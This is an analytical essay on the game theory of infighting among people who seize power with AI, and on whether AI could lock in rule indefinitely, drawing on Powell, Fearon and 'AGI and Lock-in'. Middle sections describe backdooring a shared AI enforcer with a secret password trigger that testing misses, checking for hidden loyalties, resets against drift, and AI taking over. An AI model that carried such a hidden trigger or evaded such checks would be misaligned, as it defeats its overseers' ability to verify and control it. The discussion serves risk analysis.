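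Distrust can grow if partners act on fear or on imperfect warnings. A partner might use AI to look for signs of betrayal and automatically lock his colleague out if it finds any. If he makes the system more sensitive, it will miss fewer plots but raise more false alarms. His colleague is then more likely to be attacked by mistake, and responds by making his own system more sensitive.

Suppose each partner's system has a 5 percent risk of a mistaken attack, plus half of the risk he sees in the other's system. Both risks settle at 10 percent, which the partners can tolerate. If each system instead adds seven tenths of the other's risk, both settle at about 17 percent. The partners tolerate a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14 percent, so both try to seize power.

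The partners could agree to make their systems less sensitive, but neither could easily verify that the other had. The agreement would depend partly on how long each man would wait to be sure in a crisis. Schelling suggests making surprise harder instead. If two distrustful partners each need a padlock on the vault and one cannot afford his, the other should buy it for him. A partner who understands AI might similarly benefit from paying for his colleague's defences.

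### When one partner is growing stronger

The game treats the partners as equals, but a partner may also attack because he expects to be weaker later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) builds on three commitment problems that the political scientist James Fearon described in 1995. A declining side may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Either side may fight to get the advantage of striking first. And two sides may be unable to settle a dispute because any concession would make one of them stronger in later disputes, as merging the RSF into Sudan's army would have done.

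Powell argues that a large, rapid shift in power lies behind all three. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that in the case of a first strike, a side that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) finds the same mechanism in research on revolutions and civil wars, as well as wars between states.

Suppose a general would have a 60 percent chance of winning a fight with his partner today, but only a 30 percent chance next year, once the partner's AI is ready. A fight would destroy a fifth of everything they control. If the general fights now, he can expect 60 percent of the remaining four fifths, or 48 percent of the present total. If he waits, his partner could expect 56 percent from fighting next year and would accept nothing less, which leaves the general with at most 44 percent. The partner can promise him more, but the general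 can't trust him to keep that promise once the partner is stronger, so the general fights now. If the general's chance of winning would fall only to 40 percent, he could hope for up to 52 percent next year and would have reason to wait.

For partners who care almost as much about the future as the present, Powell's model implies that the declining one attacks if

Δ > *d* / (1 − *d*),

where Δ is the fall in his chance of winning and *d* is the share of the total that a fight destroys.

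| Share a fight would destroy | Fall in his chance of winning that leads him to attack |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
| 50% or more | No fall is large enough |

Partners are therefore more likely to fight if fighting does little damage. A civil war between two armies might ruin the country they are fighting to control, as Sudan's has. Locking a colleague out of the command system might damage almost nothing, so even a small expected loss of power would be a reason to do it first.

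Whether a declining partner attacks depends on how much he will lose before his next chance to act. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the total, he will not attack to prevent a loss of three points a year, even if it continues for ten years, but he will attack to prevent a loss of 30 points at once. A ruler who automates his army slowly may therefore meet less resistance than one who does it in a few months, much as Svolik's dictators succeed by taking power in small steps.

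### What AI would change

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasoning to states, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The essay is about rival countries, but two members of the same ruling group could have the same fear. AI could change how fast and secret a betrayal is, how many people it takes, and how long the victory lasts. The two-person game gives a rough idea of which changes would matter most.

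| Change to the game | How sure a partner must be of the other before he shares |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| A betrayed partner has time to save 20 | 67% |
| Seizing power alone pays 49 | 97% |
| Seizing power alone pays 90 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Every payoff is ten times larger | 86% |

Human plots are often slow enough for the victim to rally some troops or escape with part of his fortune. In the second row, he can save 20, so he loses less by trusting the wrong partner, and the partners need less confidence in each other. An AI system that seized every account and communications link within minutes would remove that protection.

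Secrecy makes 86 percent confidence harder to reach, though it doesn't change the payoffs. A general can try to count his colleague's tanks, but he may not know how many copies of an AI model the colleague is running or whom they obey. He may also underestimate the colleague's strength and offer him too little to keep him content. Fearon regarded such private information, which each side has reasons to misrepresent, as another main cause of war.

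The effect of a permanent victory is less obvious. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution with overwhelming force and reliably loyal AI could prevent anyone from overthrowing it. A defeated partner could then never take revenge, but permanence would make both sole rule and a share of power more valuable. The last row shows that if both values rise by the same proportion, the partners need exactly as much trust as before. Permanence encourages betrayal only if it raises the value of ruling alone by a larger proportion than the value of sharing.

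Wealth could make partners more willing to share. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that a society with advanced AI could be extremely rich, and someone who already owns half of an enormous fortune may not care much about the other half. But no amount of wealth would satisfy a partner who wants to be supreme.

AI could also reduce the number of accomplices a betrayal requires. A partner who needs only AI doesn't have to recruit anyone who might inform on him or refuse at the last moment.

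He has to trust the AI, though. If an attempt yields 90 when it succeeds but leaves him with nothing half the time, it is worth only 45 on average against a loyal partner, the same as in the original game. Unreliable AI could therefore hold partners together until one of them decides his system has become good enough.

### Allies who expect to be replaced

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups raised the possibility that a successful coup leader would replace all his human allies with AI. An ally who expects this is in the position of Powell's declining general. The leader needs him today but may not next year, so he has little reason to trust the leader's promises about next year.

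Suppose an officer will receive 60 if a coup succeeds and the new ruler keeps him, and nothing otherwise. With his help, the coup has a 70 percent chance of success. He could instead report it to the government for a guaranteed reward of 20. If *k* is the chance that a successful leader would keep him, helping is worth 0.7 × 60 × *k*, or 42*k*, so informing is worth more when *k* is below about 48 percent. In selectorate theory, a new ruler still needs supporters, so an officer who joins the coup has some chance of being kept. If AI can do all the supporters' jobs, that chance could fall to zero.

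The leader has no easy way to reassure the officer. He could pay him in advance, but the officer might take the money and still inform on him. The leader could give him control over some of the AI, which would protect the officer but also let him threaten the leader. Hiding the plan may be easiest. An army has many ordinary reasons to automate supply, planning and surveillance, and an officer may not realise that his command is next until it has lost its importance.

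Even allies who understand the danger may not act in time. Some will think the leader means to replace everyone but them. Others will wait for a braver colleague to speak. Rewarding the first informer and imprisoning the rest would give them a reason to hurry. But the leader may notice that they are nervous and arrest them first, as in Schelling's example of the gang.

Allies are most dangerous to the leader while he still depends on them. Each job he hands to AI gives them more reason to defect but less power to do so. If they do nothing, he may eventually be safe from them. This supports the view that infighting could stop an AI-enabled coup or break up the group soon afterwards, but it gives much less reason to expect a break-up once AI has replaced everyone who could rebel.

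### Could AI enforce the bargain?

The same technology might let partners make promises they cannot make now. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that people who disagree strongly but are willing to compromise could jointly design AI systems with the compromise as their goal, then give these systems enough military power to enforce it. If this worked, the general in the earlier example would not have to rely on his partner's word, because the AI would stop the partner from breaking it.

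Powell uses the example of arbitration. Two companies can save the cost of a court case by accepting an arbitrator's decision, but only if the loser can't ignore it. Rivals for a prize they can't divide, such as the post of supreme leader, don't have to fight either. They could draw lots, with each given the same chance of winning as they would have in a war, and avoid the damage. The difficulty is making the loser accept the result, which an armed AI might be able to do.

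The enforcer would not have to work every time. Suppose it stops a betrayal with probability *r*. If it succeeds, a loyal partner keeps his 50 and a disloyal one gets nothing. Otherwise, the original game applies. Even if seizing power alone is worth 90, sharing is always the better choice when *r* is above 4/9, or about 44 percent, so partners with a reliable enforcer would hardly need to trust each other.

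But this calculation treats failures as random. A partner who has secretly altered the AI knows that it will not stop him, so for him *r* is zero. His colleague may believe that *r* is 90 percent and may have given up his own troops because of it, so a corrupted enforcer would be worse for the colleague than no enforcer.

The partners would have to check the AI before arming it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests testing copies in simulated crises, studying their internal computations, resetting them often to versions that have passed the tests, and having several systems make important decisions by majority vote. It also points out that such testing could miss an AI designed to misbehave only when given an input that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a huge number. A partner who chose the number would know its factors and could use them as a password, while his colleague might test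 the system for years without finding them.

The paper proposes closing this gap with extra supervision whenever such an unusual input appears, and with tools for reading an AI's beliefs and intentions directly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually develop advanced AI that people or other AI systems could understand well. They are describing an institution that already dominates its rivals and can take its time. Partners who fear betrayal next month would have to finish their checks sooner and might accept weaker ones.

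If AI helps to check the shared system, somebody also has to check that AI, because a partner who supplies both could corrupt both. Each partner could bring his own checker, built by engineers he trusts. If three independent checkers each have a 60 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, all three will miss it only about 6 percent of the time. If all three are copies of the same model and miss the same things, they will miss it 40 percent of the time.

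More checkers also mean more false alarms. If each of three independent checkers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly reporting tampering, the chance of at least one false report is 27 percent. A partner who sees such a report must decide whether to believe his colleague's denial or strike first. The checks could therefore start the fight they were meant to prevent, unless the partners agree beforehand to stop the system and investigate together.

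Independent checking would be easier for partners with similar technical skill than for an AI company's chief executive and two generals, because the generals would probably have to rely on experts the chief executive had trained or recommended. Schelling's advice about the padlock suggests that the chief executive should help the generals hire their own experts if he wants the bargain to last. If he refuses, the generals have some reason to doubt that he wants it to last.

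Handing over the weapons is also dangerous, because the first partner to put his troops under the shared AI would be exposed until the others followed. The partners could reduce the danger by transferring a few units at a time, so that no single step changed the balance enough to make an attack worthwhile. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the related suggestion that rulers could build a stable institution gradually and improve it as they gained experience. But a slow transfer would give a dishonest partner more time to prepare, and after the last step everyone would still rely on the AI.

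### One shared AI or several rival ones

The case for sharing one AI is strongest if all the partners can rely on it. A system that protected every partner and made each of them extremely rich would leave them little to gain by fighting. If they had separate systems, one partner's AI might improve itself or invent a weapon before the others could respond, so the others would have reason to attack first.

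Partners who share an AI may give it conflicting orders. If it obeys any one of them, whoever first orders it to lock out the others wins, so sharing the system makes a surprise attack easier. Requiring everyone's consent would prevent this, but one partner could then block urgent repairs until the others made concessions.

Majority voting causes a different problem in a group of three. Fear of being expelled next can hold three commanders of unequal strength together, but equal votes remove that fear. After two members had voted out the third, neither could outvote the other, so the machine that enforced the votes would have made it safer to betray a colleague. The partners could prevent this by requiring unanimity for expulsions and a majority for everything else, but they would then need a rule for what counted as an expulsion, since cutting off a colleague's access for "maintenance" might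 have the same effect.

The advantage of separate systems is that a partner can use his own AI to inspect the shared one, and a single command cannot disarm him. The group might therefore give the shared AI control of its weapons and let each member keep a weaker AI for inspections. The weaker AIs would have to be good enough to detect a hidden loyalty but not strong enough to overthrow the group, and nobody has shown that such a level of capability exists.

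Partners are most likely to agree on an enforcer while each still thinks he could lose a fight. Someone who expects his AI to give him a decisive lead within months has little reason to help build a system that would stop him from using that lead. If his colleagues also expect him to gain it, they have reason to attack him before the negotiations are over.

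## Could a small group with AI rule indefinitely?

Suppose the partners survive the dangerous early period and put AI systems they all trust in control of their weapons. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AI able to do every task as well and as cheaply as a person would make lock-in possible, meaning that the same rulers or goals stay in place for a very long time with little chance of change. They think an institution with such AI could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. They claim this is feasible, not that it is likely.

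To rule indefinitely, a small group would need an extremely low risk of collapse. About 2 percent of the monarchies in Geddes and colleagues' data collapsed each year. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent, roughly a thirtieth of the monarchies' rate. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be a thousand times lower still.

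### Four causes of instability

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have brought down or changed governments, and explain why each might stop mattering.

| Cause | Past example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government, or one group that dominates every other |
| Ageing and death | A new leader has different views from the old one | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
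| New technology and values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant group can survive inventions that favour its opponents |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | AI does the soldiers' work and watches everyone else |

AI protects a ruling group least against foreign intervention, because a group that rules one country still has neighbours. Those neighbours can also unsettle the group without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the paper cites, argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

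The rulers could guard against rebellion by assigning an AI to watch each person around the clock. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022, computing power at least equal to a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. Computing has become between six and 300 times cheaper each decade. If that continued, the yearly cost per person would fall below $900 in eight to 26 years. They think a dominant group could probably manage with much less surveillance.

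Their answer on new technology is that a powerless faction outside the ruling group is unlikely to invent something that overcomes a group with unlimited loyal AI. But one of the rulers might get the invention first, and his partners would then have the same reason to attack him that Powell's declining general has to attack.

### How AI could preserve a goal

The rulers would first have to record what they want in enough detail to settle new cases. A written text leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. The rulers could instead store an AI mind that had discussed a wide range of hard cases with them, and consult it when a new case came up.

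They would then have to keep the record intact. Suppose each stored copy has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a particular error. If they compare three copies and use the majority version, it will contain the error about once in 3,400 times. With nine copies, that falls to about once in 80 million. If they keep copies on every continent, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

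Voting works only if the copies are already fairly reliable, as Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks, explained in the Future of Life Institute podcast *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025). If each copy were wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among three would be wrong 65 percent of the time, and a vote among nine would be wrong 73 percent of the time.

An AI's aims might also shift as it works. An AI security chief has to learn about new weapons and plots, and this might change its aims. Regular resets to a tested version would limit this drift. If each system had a 0.1 percent chance of drifting in any month, about 11 percent would have drifted after ten years without a reset. With monthly resets, the share would stay at or below 0.1 percent.

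Some jobs need years of accumulated knowledge, which a reset would erase. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having less experienced copies supervise the experienced system in these jobs. For example, an AI doing research might think about a problem for a long time, while copies that had spent much less time on it approved or rejected each new design. Before a very important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed.

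If they could not agree, a cautious institution could pick a safe, second-best option and keep its AI away from the question in future. It could even stop all research in philosophy and technology. This is partly why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, since a society willing to stagnate has fewer new situations to handle. They are less sure that AI would keep its goals, and admit they cannot rule out every source of drift.

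### What if dictators stopped ageing?

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that regimes usually survive a dictator's death in office, but his successor may govern very differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) as arguing that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In his own summary of the chapter (Econlib, 2005), Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao.

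Caplan thinks revolutions favour bloodthirsty true believers, so there is little hope of improvement until the founding generation dies. Even then, he writes in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, China was "amazingly lucky" to get Deng instead of another fanatic. *A Hard Act to Follow* (Torigian, 2023) also describes the successions after Stalin and Mao as bringing in more reform-minded leaders. The title of Torigian's book on these struggles, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, suggests that neither successor won simply because his colleagues wanted reform.

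An estimate that Sandberg described in a podcast, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), seems to suggest the opposite. He used a statistical model to measure how a leader's age affects his risk of losing power, then removed that effect. This added four years to the average authoritarian leader's rule of about 12 years. His explanation was that few dictators die at home in bed and most fall to the powerful people around them.

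Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote in 2023 that Sandberg would publish the results, but he seems not to have done so, which means other researchers cannot check his method or margin of error. His 12-year starting point is well above the 7.2-year mean in Svolik's data, which suggests he used a different set of leaders.

Both men could be right, because a few rulers can last very long without raising the average much. Suppose rivals overthrow 90 of 100 dictators after ten years, and the other ten die in office after 30. The average reign is 12 years. If those ten did not age and ruled for 70 years instead, the average would rise only to 16. A commenter in *Forever Leaders*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, made the same point about Stalin. According to Wiblin and Harris, Caplan gave an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still have been ruling in 2018 if he had found a way to live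 forever. That implies only about a 0.3 percent chance of losing power each year for 65 years.

Another difference is that Sandberg estimated how long leaders stay in power, whereas Caplan was interested in what their regimes do. Mao's death changed life in China enormously, although the same party went on governing.

Sandberg's estimate also assumes that the danger from rivals stays the same, but AI might reduce it. The invented figures below compare the average time in power of a ruler who never ages with that of one who dies after 30 years if nobody has removed him.

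| Yearly risk from rivals | Dies after 30 years | Never ages |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | about 14 years | 16 years |
| 0.625% | about 27 years | 160 years |

Ending ageing adds about two years in the first row and 133 in the second, so Sandberg's result is reassuring only while rivals remain dangerous. He says in Unnatural Selection's *Neurotech* that a global totalitarian surveillance state might be very stable.

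Longer lives could also make rivals more dangerous. In the earlier example based on Tullock's idea, a son of 35 waits because he expects to rule for 25 years after his father dies. If his father never ages, he gains nothing by waiting, and even a risky coup starts to look worthwhile. The same is true of any colleague who wants the top job, unless AI has taken away his means of rebelling.

### Where infighting returns

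Lock-in requires AI that reliably pursues the goals its builders choose, which developers in 2026 cannot guarantee. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant group could settle for solving an easier version of this reliability problem. The group would need only human-level AI, and it could use slow, expensive checks because it would have no competitors to keep up with. If nobody solves the problem before such AI is in wide use, they expect the AI itself to take over, replacing the group's rule with its own.

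A junta with foreign enemies could not wait and might have to use whatever AI was fastest. The paper also does not show that a few people could acquire uncontested power, or that they could share power peacefully while acquiring it.

Even a dominant group would have to agree on what the AI should preserve. Five rulers might easily agree that it should protect them, make them rich and keep everyone else out of power. They would find it harder to agree on who outranks whom, or who inherits a dead member's share. Partners often put off such questions, but these five would be giving their answers to an AI that might enforce them for a thousand years.

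Storing digital copies of the rulers' brains would not guarantee an end to infighting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that even copies of one person could come into conflict, because each might pursue its own happiness.

Partners would also have reason to seize control of the safeguards, because somebody has to decide which version of the AI is the original and what counts as drift. The paper favours a central source of interpretation, so that different parts of the institution do not develop different readings of the goal, and suggests having several interpreters in case one fails. In a ruling group, whoever chose the interpreters would hold much of the power. A partner who controlled the resets could use one to erase the AI's knowledge that he was plotting.

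The rulers could prevent fights over control of the AI system by giving up the power to change it. None of them would then gain by capturing it, but they would all be bound by whatever they had wanted when they switched it on. If they kept the power to amend it, they could correct their mistakes but could also fight over the amendments. If they had one serious quarrel each century, and each quarrel had a 10 percent chance of destroying the arrangement, it would have a 35 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1-in-40,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

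The partners might also have to decide quickly what terms to lock in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect advanced AI to speed up the changes that cause wars and shifts in power, so rulers might need much more stability just to live out their natural lives. The median tenure in Svolik's data corresponds to a yearly risk of about 18 percent that a new dictator loses power. If ten years' worth of crises arrived in one year, that risk would be about 86 percent. Under that pressure, the partners might lock in terms that some of them already resented.

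Rule by a few could continue even if a quarrel destroyed their arrangement. According to the paper, a society with some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will probably enter one eventually. The same reasoning applies to a group that keeps splitting. If each split has a one-in-ten chance of leaving a winner who can make his own rule permanent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten splits will do so. Democracy might return first, and could protect itself with similar methods, but otherwise infighting would only determine whose rule became permanent.

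### How likely is permanent rule?

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare's 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours, estimates the risk over roughly the next century. It gives a 25 percent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that a leader or group will then try to establish it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.3 percent, or 1 in 330. 80,000 Hours is "pretty uncertain" about all three numbers.

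The first version of the profile put the risk at about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundred times lower than in the updated version. This was the product of a 10 percent chance of AI that gives its owner a decisive lead, a 3 percent chance that a totalitarian state gets it first, and a 1 percent chance that this state can keep power forever. 80,000 Hours says it updated the article in response to feedback.

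David Althaus criticised the original figure. Clare had argued that most countries would have strong reasons to oppose a totalitarian superpower. Althaus replied that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. Autocracies produce perhaps 20 to 25 percent of the world's output, so a coalition of them might control part of the future without conquering everyone else. He agreed that permanent control of the whole world was very unlikely. But he thought there was perhaps a more than 1 percent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a significant part of the future and cause suffering on an enormous scale.

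The profile's current calculation still has a related weakness. The last of its three probabilities requires a decisive advantage over rivals, but a regime might not need one to rule a single powerful country permanently if foreign governments were content to leave it alone. The profile suggests that such rule may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

Caplan's estimate, which 80,000 Hours quotes, is higher but covers a longer period. He gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He lowers this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains.

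None of these estimates includes infighting as a separate factor. If the 5 percent in the 80,000 Hours calculation left it out completely, and infighting would break up nine out of ten groups that would otherwise have succeeded, the overall risk would fall from 1 in 330 to 1 in 3,300. That is a much smaller change than the one between the two versions of the article. The risk would fall by less if some winners of the infighting made their own rule permanent.
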